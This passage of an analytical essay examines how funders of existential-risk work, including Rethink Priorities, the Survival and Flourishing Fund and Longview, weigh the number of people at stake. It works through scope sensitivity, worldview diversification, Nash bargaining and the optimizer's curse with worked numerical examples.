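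Rethink Priorities found that the time until extinction and the speed of expansion affected the results far more than any other factor, including the value of each life. The average for a project could be positive in one set of 150,000 runs of the model and negative in the next, because it depended on the few runs in which the project saved or destroyed a vast civilisation. The average stabilised only after billions of runs.

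The size of the future is very uncertain, as a related model illustrates. In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, Clatterbuck (2024) describes how Arvo Muñoz Morán of Rethink Priorities combined several assumptions about future risk and growth. In his model, if risk soon falls and value grows with the cube of time, the future is worth 110 million times as much as it would be with constant risk and constant value. Clatterbuck concludes that improving the course of the future might matter more than preventing extinction.

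Rethink Priorities chose the cut-off because the far future is so uncertain. That uncertainty limits what a model can estimate, but it is no reason to think people born in 3024 matter less. In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, Vasco Grilo supports the cut-off by arguing that the effects of well-measured programmes fade within years or decades. But even if the benefit of preventing extinction also fades, it would presumably do so gradually, whereas the model counts a life in 3022 in full and a life in 3024 at nothing. The cut-off is most useful for testing whether a grant still looks good when benefits in the distant future are excluded.

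### The model's price for a basis point

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* reports second-hand that the model's default project reduces existential risk by 0.6 percent for $8 billion to $20 billion, and converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. But 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points, so the price should be $133 million to $333 million per basis point, or $167 to $417 per living person saved.

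Even this estimate may be too low. Because Rethink Priorities measures mitigation as a proportional cut in yearly risk, the 0.6 percent could be a share of the existing risk. If the existing risk is 10 percent, the project removes 6 basis points, at $1.3 billion to $3.3 billion per basis point. Saving a living person would then cost about $1,700 to $4,200, close to the $5,000 for bed nets. A funder who relied on the $1.6 million figure would overestimate the benefit by a factor of about 80 if the project cuts risk by 0.6 percentage points, and by a factor of more than 800 if it cuts a 10 percent risk by 0.6 percent of itself, before allowing for the chance that the project backfires.

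### Giving the far future a weight

Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund in 2026. The fund uses a newer model, which donors can also run with their own assumptions through a tool called the Donor Compass. The model scores charitable funds under different worldviews, each combining ethical commitments with beliefs about the world. It divides the future into six periods, from the next few years to everything beyond 500 years, and each worldview gives every period a weight between 0 and 1.

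Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* shows how the number of beneficiaries affects scores, using data from March 2026. The model's first worldview counts only humans and gives a weight of 0.1 to everything beyond 500 years. Under this worldview, GiveWell's fund for global health programmes scores 20,024, while Sentinel Bio, which funds work against biological catastrophes, scores 1.12 × 10^31 because preventing extinction preserves so many future lives.

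Considering only the benefits beyond 500 years, the weight would have to fall below about 2 × 10^−28 before GiveWell scored higher than Sentinel Bio, so in practice it matters only whether the weight is zero. When a commenter on the launch post asked about this, Rethink Priorities staff agreed that any weight meaningfully above zero can dominate the score. They also called it a weakness that the model largely assumes a time of perils, in which risk falls if humanity survives the present danger.

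When the model launched, 5 of the 14 worldviews that the fund used, with 30 percent of the total weight, ignored everything beyond 100 years. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, each worldview now sets two factors for each period. The "wash-out" factor allows for effects that fade or a future that turns out smaller than expected, and the "cluelessness" factor allows for best guesses that are arbitrary. Separating the two factors makes it clearer why a worldview ignores a period, but even a small factor above zero still lets far-future effects dominate the result.

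Worldviews can also give less weight to extremely good outcomes. The scores change greatly under one "upside-sceptical" profile, which gives simulation results full weight up to the 97.5th percentile, then reduces their weight to 1 percent at the 99th and to zero by the 99.9th.

| Fund | Risk-neutral score | Upside-sceptical score |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio (biosecurity) | 1.12 × 10^31 | −5.18 × 10^29 |
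| Longview Philanthropy's nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10^31 | −5.21 × 10^29 |
| Longview Philanthropy's AI fund | 1.10 × 10^30 | −2.71 × 10^31 |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The sceptical scores for extinction work are negative because the profile removes the best outcomes and leaves the harmful ones, and they are still astronomically large. Someone who distrusts huge numbers should presumably distrust huge harms as well as huge benefits, but this profile removes only the benefits. The number of future people therefore still determines the result, but it now counts against the grant.

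The AI fund scores only a tenth as much as biosecurity even in the risk-neutral column. This gap must come mainly from assumptions about how likely each catastrophe is and how much a grant changes its probability, because the number of future people lost is the same whatever causes extinction. Rethink Priorities warns that small changes in how it divides total extinction risk between AI, biological and nuclear causes can shift a significant part of the allocation.

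### Dividing the money before counting

Worldview diversification divides the budget between ethical outlooks first, so their scores don't have to be compared with each other. For example, the foundation with $10 million could split the money between two managers, one who counts only people alive today and one who counts 10^14 people. If the trustees think the first manager has an 80 percent chance of being right about ethics and the second has a 20 percent chance, they would give the first $8 million and the second $2 million.

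Suppose bed nets save a life for $5,000 and reducing extinction risk by one basis point costs $20 billion, Cotra's conservative figure. With the whole $10 million, nets would save 2,000 people. Extinction research would save 400 people in expectation by the first manager's count and 5 million by the second's. The managers therefore choose different grants, and the foundation spends $8 million on nets and $2 million on extinction research. If reducing extinction risk cost much less, both managers would choose extinction research, and the division of money between them wouldn't matter.

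The trustees could instead average the two counts, weighting each by the chance it is right. Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness. Extinction research would then be worth 0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 5,000,000 = 1,000,320 lives, about 500 times as much as the nets, and would get all $10 million. The table shows what happens as the second manager's count of people rises.

| People the second manager counts | Chance of being right that is enough to win all $10 million by averaging | Second manager's budget under the 80/20 division |
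|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 1 in 3,100 | $2 million |
| 10^18 | 1 in 31 million | $2 million |
| 10^24 | 1 in 31 trillion | $2 million |

If the trustees average across views, a view they almost certainly reject can determine the whole allocation if the number of beneficiaries it implies is large enough. If they divide the budget between managers instead, that number affects what the second manager buys but can't increase that manager's budget.

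Rethink Priorities gets the same pattern from its own data. With 80 percent confidence in the upside-sceptical worldview and 20 percent in the risk-neutral one, dividing $10 million between the worldviews gives GiveWell $8 million and Sentinel Bio $2 million, while averaging their scores gives Sentinel Bio everything. Based on the scores in the table above, averaging would stop favouring Sentinel Bio only if confidence in the risk-neutral worldview fell below about 4 percent. The AI fund's score under the upside-sceptical worldview is so negative that its average would be positive only if confidence in the risk-neutral worldview exceeded 96 percent.

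A moral parliament extends the idea of the two managers. In Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool, ethical views are parties, and the size of each party reflects the user's confidence in that view. The parties can divide the money, but Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* surveys alternatives, including voting, bargaining and following the view in which one has most confidence. In the example, the last method would give all $10 million to bed nets, however many future people the second manager counted.

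### Is it right to limit the number's influence?

The best reason to divide the money is that the trustees don't know which outlook is correct, and a large number isn't evidence for the outlook that produces it. If an outlook's influence depended on how many beneficiaries it counted, anyone could gain control of the budget by assuming a larger future. Dividing the money is also fairer to outlooks that don't add up lives, such as Taurek's, which provides no total to average but could still receive a share. Rethink Priorities adds that spending everything on one cause would require extremely high confidence about ethics, risk and the effects of grants, and it doesn't think anyone is entitled to that confidence.

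The drawback is that the foundation pays different prices for the same benefit. The first manager would spend up to $5,000 to save a living person. The second would refuse to spend $10 to save the same person, because by that manager's count extinction research saves a life for $2. A child's chance of getting help could depend on which manager opened the application. This also breaks the equal-margins rule, because by either manager's count the foundation could do more good by moving money from one manager to the other. A defender can reply that the rule needs an agreed measure of good, which the trustees lack.

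That reply works only for disagreements about ethics. Suppose both managers count only living people, but one thinks extinction research saves a life for $1,000 and the other thinks it costs $25,000. If the trustees find the two estimates equally likely, spending $10 million on research saves 5,200 people in expectation. Giving half the money to each manager would save only 3,600, because the second manager would buy nets. The trustees should instead average the number of lives saved under each estimate. Rethink Priorities' worldviews combine ethical commitments with factual beliefs, so dividing money between them can give a share to a mistaken estimate as well as to a minority moral view.

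Separate budgets can also make a foundation miss good compromises. Suppose the first manager estimates that a pandemic project does 95 percent as much good per dollar as nets, and the second estimates that it does 95 percent as much as extinction research. Both would turn it down. But if they pooled their money and spent it all on the project, each would get, by their own estimate, 95 percent of the good they could have done with the full $10 million, instead of 80 percent for one and 20 percent for the other. Some real projects may be close to such a compromise. Clatterbuck suggests that protective equipment and air filtration do good even if no extinction-level pandemic is coming, and seem unlikely to backfire.

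Bargaining between the managers would find the compromise. In the method named after the mathematician John Nash, the trustees choose the option with the highest product of the managers' gains, each raised to the power of that manager's share:

(first manager's gain)^0.8 × (second manager's gain)^0.2.

Suppose each manager would gain nothing without an agreement. Multiplying the second manager's gains by 10 billion then multiplies this product by 100 for every option, so the ranking stays the same. The size of the future has no more influence than it does when the managers have separate budgets, but they can now agree on the pandemic project. For a foundation whose staff disagree about future people, this is better than strictly dividing the budget, although someone has to estimate every grant's value under each outlook.

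No method for combining different moral views is generally accepted. The Cross-Cause Fund launched with nine methods, and Rethink Priorities now uses six, including Nash bargaining and maximising expected choiceworthiness. Each method proposes an allocation in steps of $2 million, and the final recommendation is a weighted average of the proposals. A very large number can still determine the result of any method that averages scores, but this affects only that method's share of the budget. Rethink Priorities' *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization* calls the evidence for any particular method weak and warns that small changes in the list of projects can radically change the results.

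Whoever sets the weights on the worldviews therefore has much of the influence over the allocation that a head-count would have had. A commenter on the launch post said that half the research team had previously advocated animal welfare work, and worried that this could bias the many judgements in the model. Rethink Priorities disputed this description of its team and replied that it publishes its assumptions so that critics can challenge specific ones. That is a reasonable answer, but a donor who uses the default settings still accepts someone else's opinion about how much weight each worldview deserves. The sums are small so far. Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund* reports that the first round distributed a little more than $700,000.

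The recommendation can also change little when beliefs about AI change. At launch, the default settings cut the estimated effectiveness of every fund outside AI safety by 40 percent, to account for the chance that AI makes the fund's work irrelevant. Rethink Priorities staff chose that figure after informally asking several people, some of them at AI companies, and said that raising it to 90 percent would not send much more money to AI. One possible reason is that, on the risk-neutral scores, a 90 percent cut would only bring biosecurity down to about the same level as AI. The budget shares of worldviews that give little weight to extreme benefits would also stay the same, and could still go to causes other than AI.

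## What AI risk funders say and do about scale

Rethink Priorities publishes its models, so donors can see how the number of beneficiaries affects the results. For most funders of AI risk work, outsiders have to infer the role of that number from statements of principle and lists of grants. These suggest that funders use the number of people at stake mainly to decide which fields to enter, and rely on judgement to choose between grants within a field.

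### Where the number of people enters

Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* contains the clearest commitment to scale. Longview, which advises major donors, wants every grant it recommends to help "as many individuals as possible, as much as possible". It counts members of future generations equally and calls itself risk-neutral, which means judging a grant by the expected number of people it helps, even if the grant will probably fail. A funder that followed these principles exactly would have a scope elasticity of 1 for the worth of an outcome.

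Longview applies the principles first when it chooses fields. It looks for neglected problems that it can make progress on quickly and whose solution would have a huge impact. Its nuclear grants focus on the most extreme nuclear risks, which are wars involving the United States, Russia and China.

When Longview's staff assess a grant, they ask what its biggest effects would be, what would happen without it, how competent the key people are, what harm it could do and how to think about its cost-effectiveness. They write down numerical predictions and the best case against the grant, and recommend it if at least two of them consider it exceptional. For that final decision they rely on judgement rather than a threshold in lives per dollar. Leaving out the number of people affected does no harm when comparing two grants to reduce extinction risk, but it matters when Longview compares an AI grant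 with a nuclear one, because many nuclear wars would leave survivors.

Coefficient Giving is most explicit about numbers in global health, where it pays at most $50 for a year of healthy life. Devex's *3 ways evidence-minded donors can prioritize their giving* reports that the foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, also set "moral weights" to compare saving lives with raising incomes. Its general guidance for grantmakers gives judgement a larger role. Michael Levine's *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* (2019) lists cost-effectiveness alongside the quality of a grantee's leaders, the grant's place among other work in the field, and predictions about the grant's results.

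Coefficient also compares most proposals only with others in the same fund. *Coefficient Giving RFP*, a call for global health proposals that take advanced AI into account, excludes work mainly about extinction-level threats, which belongs to a fund called Navigating Transformative AI. Staff considering a proposal to bring AI-discovered drugs to poor countries therefore don't have to weigh it against a proposal to prevent extinction. The foundation has to make that comparison when it sets the size of each fund.

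The Long-Term Future Fund relied on its managers' judgement. Its head, Caleb Parikh, wrote in *Does the Long-Term Future Fund provide funding for anything besides AI* in August 2025 that the managers considered a range of areas that affect the long-term future and funded whatever seemed "most promising to us". They rarely chose anything outside AI and biosecurity.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its money

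The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its procedure deserves a closer look because evaluators have to state how the value of further money falls for each applicant. The Fund calls it the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) and its rules for 2026 describe these steps:

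1. Each applicant asks for a Speculation Grant, an early grant that people chosen by Tallinn or the Fund's advisers can approve. The Survival and Flourishing Fund guarantees consideration only to applicants who receive one. They made up over 95 percent of the applications it evaluated in past rounds.
2. Evaluators called Recommenders at least skim every application that has passed this filter. They don't have to evaluate each one fully.
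3. For each application, a Recommender specifies how valuable another dollar would be at each level of funding. The Recommenders discuss their figures and revise them.
4. Tallinn specifies how much he values letting each Recommender direct another dollar.
5. An algorithm gives the Recommenders turns at distributing money, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explained for an earlier round. On each turn, a Recommender's figures determine which applicant has priority. Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

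For example, a Recommender might value the next dollar at 10 points for a research lab and 6 points for a policy group, with each value falling by 2 points for every $100,000 that organization receives. If the Recommender has $400,000 to distribute, the first $200,000 goes to the lab, which lowers the value of its next dollar to 6 points. The two organizations then split the remaining $200,000 equally, so the lab ends up with $300,000 and the policy group with $100,000. Another dollar is then worth 4 points at either one, as the equal-margins rule requires.

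The number of people at stake affects this division only through the points. It cancels out if both applicants work on preventing extinction. If the policy group works only on preventing the million-death attack, counting future people raises the lab's points but not the group's, so the lab gets more.

A Recommender can't get a larger budget by counting more beneficiaries, because Tallinn's own figures determine how much each Recommender directs. When the Fund averages the Recommenders' figures to create an additional, simulated Recommender, it adjusts them so that each Recommender has equal influence. The effect is similar to dividing a budget between managers with different ethical outlooks, except that Tallinn divides it according to whose judgement he trusts.

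That trust has a large effect. In 2025 the Main Track had six Recommenders, and the tracks on freedom and fairness had three each. The Fund had planned $2 million to $4 million for each of the smaller tracks, but the Freedom Recommenders directed $14 million and the Fairness Recommenders $1.8 million, although both groups could recommend applicants from any track.

Strong support from a small group can be enough to secure a grant, as can broad support. SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, received $1.5 million, of which $1.42 million came from the Main Track and nothing from the simulated average. FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, received $919,000, of which $676,000 came from the simulated average. In both cases, a group that recommended little or nothing may still have liked the project, since a Recommender has less reason to fund a project after others have done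 so.

The same figures can show where more money would go. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, the Fund simulated adding $5 million and $15 million to the budget. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI, had received the largest listed grant of the round, about $2 million, but would get only $20,000 of an extra $5 million. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, had received $548,000 and would get $220,000. If the budget grew by $15 million instead, METR would get an additional $1.2 million and the AI Futures Project $220,000. A donor who copied the original grants would miss this difference between how the Fund divided its original budget and how it would divide additional money.

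The S-Process makes diminishing returns unusually explicit, but a Recommender can still choose every number by intuition. If a Recommender gives 10 points to research that could protect 8 billion people and 8 points to defences that could protect a million, the algorithm will use those scores whether they come from a careful estimate of the probabilities or from scope insensitivity.

### Is judgement good enough?

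In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, Sempere criticises this reliance on intuition. He writes that grant evaluators usually depend on expert judgement with only an implicit bar for funding, and that the Long-Term Future Fund tended to spend about an hour on each grant. He accepts that intuition can work if the experts are good, and recommends using it in moderation, partly because the field lacks the tools to replace it. But he advises against using another funder's decisions as a benchmark, because if funders all defer to one another, there may be no independent estimate.

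Scope insensitivity is hard to detect when a funder's bar for grants is implicit. GiveWell publishes the threshold it raises or lowers, which it set at eight times its benchmark in November 2025, so anyone who disagrees with a grant can ask whether it meets that threshold. Critics have less to check when a grant was made because it seemed exceptional to two people, and those two people could apply a stricter standard to one proposal than to another without noticing.

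Parikh gave a partial defence, though not in reply to Sempere, when he announced in August 2026 that the Long-Term Future Fund would close. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, he argues that a shortage of evaluators' hours isn't the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He thinks that the field more urgently needs to notice important considerations that others underrate, and that people who only make grants have too little contact with the work to do this. The fund therefore relied largely on people who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organisations.

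Toma and Bell's experiment provides some support for this, since officials responded more to impact when they assessed programmes from their own field. Experience should also help someone judge whether a research plan can work. It helps less with judging how much more to pay when a hundred times as many people are at stake, because AI researchers have no more practice at that than anyone else.

The small size of the grants is a better defence of quick decisions. Since 2017 the Long-Term Future Fund had made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, or about $42,000 each. If an evaluator's time is worth $100 an hour, a 40-hour investigation would cost nearly a tenth of the average grant, and would have to improve the choice by at least that much to be worthwhile. But the fund could have spent 40 hours estimating the risk reduction from a common type of grant, such as support for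 someone moving into AI safety research, and used that estimate for 50 applications.

Feedback can't easily replace such estimates, because many of these funders expect most grants to fail. Open Philanthropy described its riskier giving as a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures. If each grant has a one in 50 chance of success, a fund that makes 50 grants has a 36 percent chance of seeing no successes. Based on unpublished research, Sempere thinks the Long-Term Future Fund's record isn't great, but also believes that the fund's value varied greatly from year to year. Donors could learn little from a few bad years about whether the managers had judged the stakes correctly.

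Lowe Lundin, who heads the fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, writes in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) that it will have full-time staff and publish quarterly reports on its grants and the reasons for them. It will mostly make grants below $150,000 to new projects. The reports could address part of Sempere's criticism if they include estimates that outsiders can check, but reasons alone would still leave the bar for funding implicit.

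Most of the old fund's remaining money, about $2.8 million, will go to existing applicants and long-term projects, mainly through a new platform called Lightcone Commons. The platform uses the S-Process and is expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round, with Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz among the funders. Recommenders on such a platform have to rate many applications on one scale. This may make them more sensitive to impact, as seeing programmes side by side did for the officials, but only if they compare the likely effects and not just how promising each team seems.

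### AI risk beside other causes

Funding for AI risk is now large enough to compare with funding for established causes. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, up more than 50 percent from 2024, and expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety alone in 2026. Lundin reports that it also raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommended programmes from $175 million to $1 billion.

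| Funder | Purpose | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | AI safety | 2026 | Over $1 billion expected |
| Coefficient Giving | GiveWell's recommendations | 2026 | $1 billion committed |
| Coefficient Giving | Biosecurity | 2026 so far | Over $150 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mostly AI risk | 2025 | $34.9 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Main round | 2026 | $14 million to $28 million expected |
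| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Climate, animals and human enhancement | 2026 | $6 million to $12 million expected |
| Longview's Frontier AI Fund | AI risk | December 2024 to September 2025 | $11.1 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Remaining balance, including $0.9 million for its successor | 2026 | About $3.7 million |

The Frontier AI Fund figure comes from Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* and covers only one of the ways Longview moves money. The amounts overlap, too, because the Long-Term Future Fund is giving its successor a grant and will spend other money through a platform that Tallinn also supports. Adding up the table would therefore not give total spending on AI risk.

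GiveWell made $418 million in grants in 2025 and expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Coefficient plans to give at least as much to AI safety as GiveWell may grant from all its donors.

The large increase in AI safety funding is recent. From 2017 to 2024, Open Philanthropy gave about $336 million to AI safety, 12 percent of its total giving, according to an analysis quoted by Longterm Wiki. The number of people alive barely changed between 2017 and 2026 while the money grew enormously, so most of the increase must have come from something else, such as higher estimates of the risk, better projects or richer donors. This holds even though a critic could have called the 12 percent share scope neglect, since extinction would kill everyone.

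### What the shares can and cannot show

Coefficient's change of plan for GiveWell shows how misleading a single year's funding shares can be. With $1 billion for AI safety, the original $175 million for GiveWell would have made the ratio nearly six to one, while the new commitment makes it about one to one. Coefficient said it made the change mainly because it had come to expect more future donations, and called the increase a one-off surge that would fill gaps now and create opportunities for later donors. If the ratio were a moral judgement, the change would mean that Coefficient had suddenly come to value people helped by GiveWell's charities about six times as much.

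We can't tell even from a stable division of money how a funder responds to the number of lives at stake unless we know its probability estimates. For example, a foundation that values every life equally might still divide its budget equally between extinction research and defences against the million-death attack. Suppose returns diminish at the same rate in both fields, and the foundation thinks the first dollars for research reduce the probability of extinction only 1/8,000 as much as the first dollars for defences reduce the probability of the attack. An equal division is then right, because the smaller reduction in probability exactly offsets the 8,000-fold difference in deaths.

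The second foundation responds to the number of people as weakly as Toma and Bell's officials did, so it values preventing extinction only about nine times as much as preventing the attack. But it thinks research is about a ninth as effective at changing the probability, so it also divides its money equally. Both foundations make the same grants, although only the first is fully sensitive to scale, so an observer would need to see their estimates to tell them apart.

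Donors' wishes also decide how some of the money is divided before anyone compares projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to spend 30 percent of its 2026 money on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement because it wants to support areas that its earlier rounds may have overlooked. Each theme has its own money and its own Recommenders, so the number of people who would benefit from the best AI proposal can't change that allocation. Someone who gives to Longview's Frontier AI Fund has also already chosen AI.

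A funder may also want to spend more on a cause than it can spend well. Lundin cites an estimate that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give, and expects organisations to be scarcer than money. Finding founders and staff takes time. If every good AI safety group already has as much as it can use, a funder who cares about scale may give the next dollar to malaria, or spend small sums helping new AI safety groups start.

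The Survival and Flourishing Fund's totals may partly reflect the supply of projects. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* shows that the Fund gave away more than the maximum it had announced in each of its six rounds from the second half of 2022 to 2025. In 2025 it gave away $34.9 million after planning for at most $20 million. Applications may have been better than Tallinn expected, or he may have had more to give. The number of beneficiaries explains neither change, because it was the same when the Fund made its estimates.

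Legal and practical constraints also affect which grants funders make. Parikh says that many of the grants he was most excited about created legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the Long-Term Future Fund, and that he began to limit what he would consider. The risky grants included those to individuals, to companies and for work close to politics. The absence of a grant can therefore mean that an organisation could not easily make it, even though its managers thought it would do a great deal of good.

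Small donors may soon see a similar effect. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) says the organisation relied on the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund to distribute its donors' money, and that both are closing. Of the eight possible replacements it approached, only Longview's nuclear fund was ready for evaluation in 2026. Donations from October onwards may go partly to nuclear policy or wait until 2027. If nuclear work gets a larger share for a few months, it will be because its evaluators were available, not because nuclear war threatens more people than AI.

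Longview closed its fund for a reason that also has little to do with how much is at stake. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* says that running a public fund across several causes takes sustained attention, and that Longview is better placed to advise major donors. The fund had granted over $3.5 million since August 2022. Closing it will reduce what small donors give through Longview, even if Longview moves more money to AI risk in other ways.

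Spending patterns can still rule out some combinations of beliefs. A foundation that counts only people alive today can sensibly fund both bed nets and extinction research if another basis point of risk reduction costs about $4 billion, which is within the range of published estimates. If the foundation counts 10^14 people, the corresponding cost is $50 trillion, more than 40 times even the price implied by Jones's baseline. A foundation that buys nets with money it could spend on either cause can't be allocating its whole budget by the larger count. It must be giving some weight to another ethical outlook or reserving money for health for some other reason.

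## Checking a round of grants

A foundation's grants don't reveal how it responds to the number of people at stake, but its staff can find out by writing down their estimates and comparing them. They can take five steps before approving a round of grants:

1. Work out the price per expected beneficiary for every grant.
2. Put all the proposals on one page and decide on them together.
3. For each proposal, ask what the maximum price would be if ten times as many people were at stake.
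4. If the answer rises less than tenfold, work out how much of the gap diminishing returns explain.
5. Check whether the same people are at stake in all the grants.

Two aids, the price per beneficiary and the shared page, made officials more sensitive to impact in Toma and Bell's experiment. The Office of Evaluation Sciences suggests that officials would also respond more to impact if they made their funding decisions together on one day.

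### Three proposals on one page

Suppose a foundation is considering three $10 million grants. The figures are invented, except that saving a life with bed nets does cost about $5,000.

| Grant | People at stake | Reduction in probability | Lives saved in expectation | Price per life | Maximum price at $5,000 per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction research | 8 billion | 0.01 basis points | 8,000 | $1,250 | $40 million |
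| Defences against an attack | 1 million | 0.1 percentage points | 1,000 | $10,000 | $5 million |
| Bed nets | | | 2,000 | $5,000 | $10 million |

If the foundation approves all three grants, it pays eight times as much to save a life through the defences as through the research. The defences also cost twice their maximum price.

The price per life saved with nets needs checking, because the maximum prices depend on it. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, updated in September 2025, gives an average of $5,500 for the nets it funded from 2022 to 2024. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date*, from August 2026, estimates that a $276 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo will avert 67,000 deaths, or one for about $4,100. The price varies by place, from $3,000 to $8,000 according to GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023). Across that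 range, $10 million spent on nets saves 1,250 to 3,333 people, so the order of the three grants stays the same.

The tenfold question tests the judgement of the foundation's own staff. Suppose a programme officer would pay at most $5 million for the defences, and at most $8 million if the attack could kill 10 million people. The second price should be $50 million, ten times the first, but the officer's answers imply an elasticity of only about 0.2. A limited budget explains a little of the difference. If the foundation has $100 million to spend and logarithmic returns on its other grants, it should pay about $4.9 million to save 1,000 people and $39 million to save 10,000. That is an eightfold rise, whereas the officer's price rose by only 60 percent.

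The officer may have a good reason. If the defences would work less well against a larger attack, the officer should lower the estimated reduction in probability, so that colleagues can see and question that judgement. The officer may instead believe that each further life adds less value, but that ethical view should apply to every grant. If the officer can give no such reason, or abandons the $8 million after seeing the calculation, the flat response was a mistake. Asking different people about the two versions works best, because anyone who has just named a price for a million people can guess why the number has changed.

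Diminishing returns could also explain why the research gets no more money than the nets. To find out, staff can ask the institute what it would drop if it received $9 million instead of $10 million. If the last $1 million would save 200 people, that part costs $5,000 per life, the same as nets, and $10 million is the right amount even though the average cost is only $1,250 per life. The same question might lead to a smaller grant for the defences. If the first $2 million would save 500 people, at $4,000 each, the foundation should fund only that part.

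Finally, funders are right to give the number of beneficiaries no weight when the same people are at stake in every grant, because that number then cancels out of the comparison.

### How easily the order changes

The research ranks first because of its estimated reduction in extinction risk, which nobody can measure. If the actual reduction is a tenth of the estimate, the research saves 800 people in expectation and ranks last.

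| Lives saved in expectation | Research | Defences | Nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 8,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Research a tenth as effective | 800 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Research a tenth as effective, and one future generation of 8 billion also counts | 1,600 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Counting a future generation as large as the present one raises the research to second place. For the research to match the nets, the funder would have to count 12 billion future people.

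The last row assumes that the population recovers from the attack and that the children saved by nets don't make the next generation larger. If every life saved today also led to one more life in the next generation, the defences would score 2,000 and the nets 4,000, and the research would rank last again. A funder who counts descendants for one grant should therefore check whether the other grants would also lead to more descendants.

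Staff can also work out how wrong the estimate would have to be to change the decision. The research beats the nets if it achieves more than a quarter of what the institute claims, or about 30 percent at GiveWell's latest price for nets. Staff can debate whether the true effect exceeds a quarter of the claim more easily than whether it is exactly 0.01 basis points.

### A huge number with a weak probability

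A funder that corrects its insensitivity to numbers can end up giving them too much weight. Suppose a fourth applicant asks for $10 million, counts 10^14 future people and claims a one-in-a-billion chance of saving them all. On those figures, the grant would save 100,000 lives in expectation, at $100 each, and would beat everything else in the round. But the staff have no way to tell a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance. At one in a trillion, the grant would save 100 lives in expectation, at $100,000 each.

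GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) criticises the argument that charities working against extinction must be best because "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough. It also says that if donors ranked charities only by estimated value, charities would have a strong incentive to claim enormous benefits and hide details that might cast doubt on those claims.

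Honest applicants can exaggerate too. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) describes a hypothetical person who is as likely to overestimate a small probability tenfold as to underestimate it tenfold. This person's estimates are too high on average, because an overestimate adds far more than an underestimate removes. If the true chance is one in a billion, estimates of one in 10 billion, one in a billion and one in 100 million average 3.7 in a billion.

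Russell's title refers to a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a wallet and promises an enormous reward. The victim thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying, but the stranger can always raise the reward until the expected value favours paying. Russell finds that allowing for one's own errors gives a reason to reject many such offers, but some rewards are still large enough to justify accepting. Correcting estimates in this way therefore helps a funder compare realistic grants, but doesn't settle whether fanaticism is right.

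### The optimiser's curse

Honest, unbiased estimates can also mislead a funder. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that if someone picks the option with the highest estimate, its true value will on average be lower than that estimate. Each estimate contains some error, and the highest one is probably highest partly because its error inflated it.

Suppose three grants would each save 1,000 people, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 500. The highest of the three estimates will average about 1,425, so the foundation should expect the grant it picks to save about 425 fewer people than estimated. The expected shortfall drops from 0.85 standard deviations to 0.54 if the grants' true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.21 if they are two apart. The chance of choosing the best grant rises from a third to 73 percent in the first case and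 92 percent in the second. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which fixed a simulation error in the original paper that had put the two shortfalls at 0.22 and 0.05 respectively.

The curse also favours the proposals that funders know least about. *The best cause will disappoint you*, a blog post by titotal, simulates a charity evaluator comparing 30 programmes, half of them well grounded and half speculative. The true values of the two kinds had the same average and spread, but the errors in the speculative estimates were four times as large. A speculative programme had the highest estimate 93 percent of the time, and was usually the wrong choice. An evaluator who ignored the speculative programmes and funded the grounded one with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives as one who always funded the highest estimate overall.

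Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) points out that the optimizer's curse can also affect people who compare causes informally, without explicit estimates. A grantmaker who uses judgement to pick the most exciting of 200 applications is still picking the one most likely to have been overrated.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the funder would have expected from such a grant before seeing the estimate. The corrected value is

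α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior,

where the weight α is

α = 1/(1 + (spread of the errors ÷ spread of the true values)²).

If the errors are half as large as the real differences between grants, α is 0.8 and the funder can take the estimate almost literally. If they are twice as large, α is 0.2.

Suppose the foundation expects a typical $10 million grant to save 1,000 people, with a standard deviation of 1,000. These figures and the sizes of the errors below are invented.

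| Grant | Estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Weight on the estimate | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction research | 8,000 | 3,000 | 0.1 | 1,700 |
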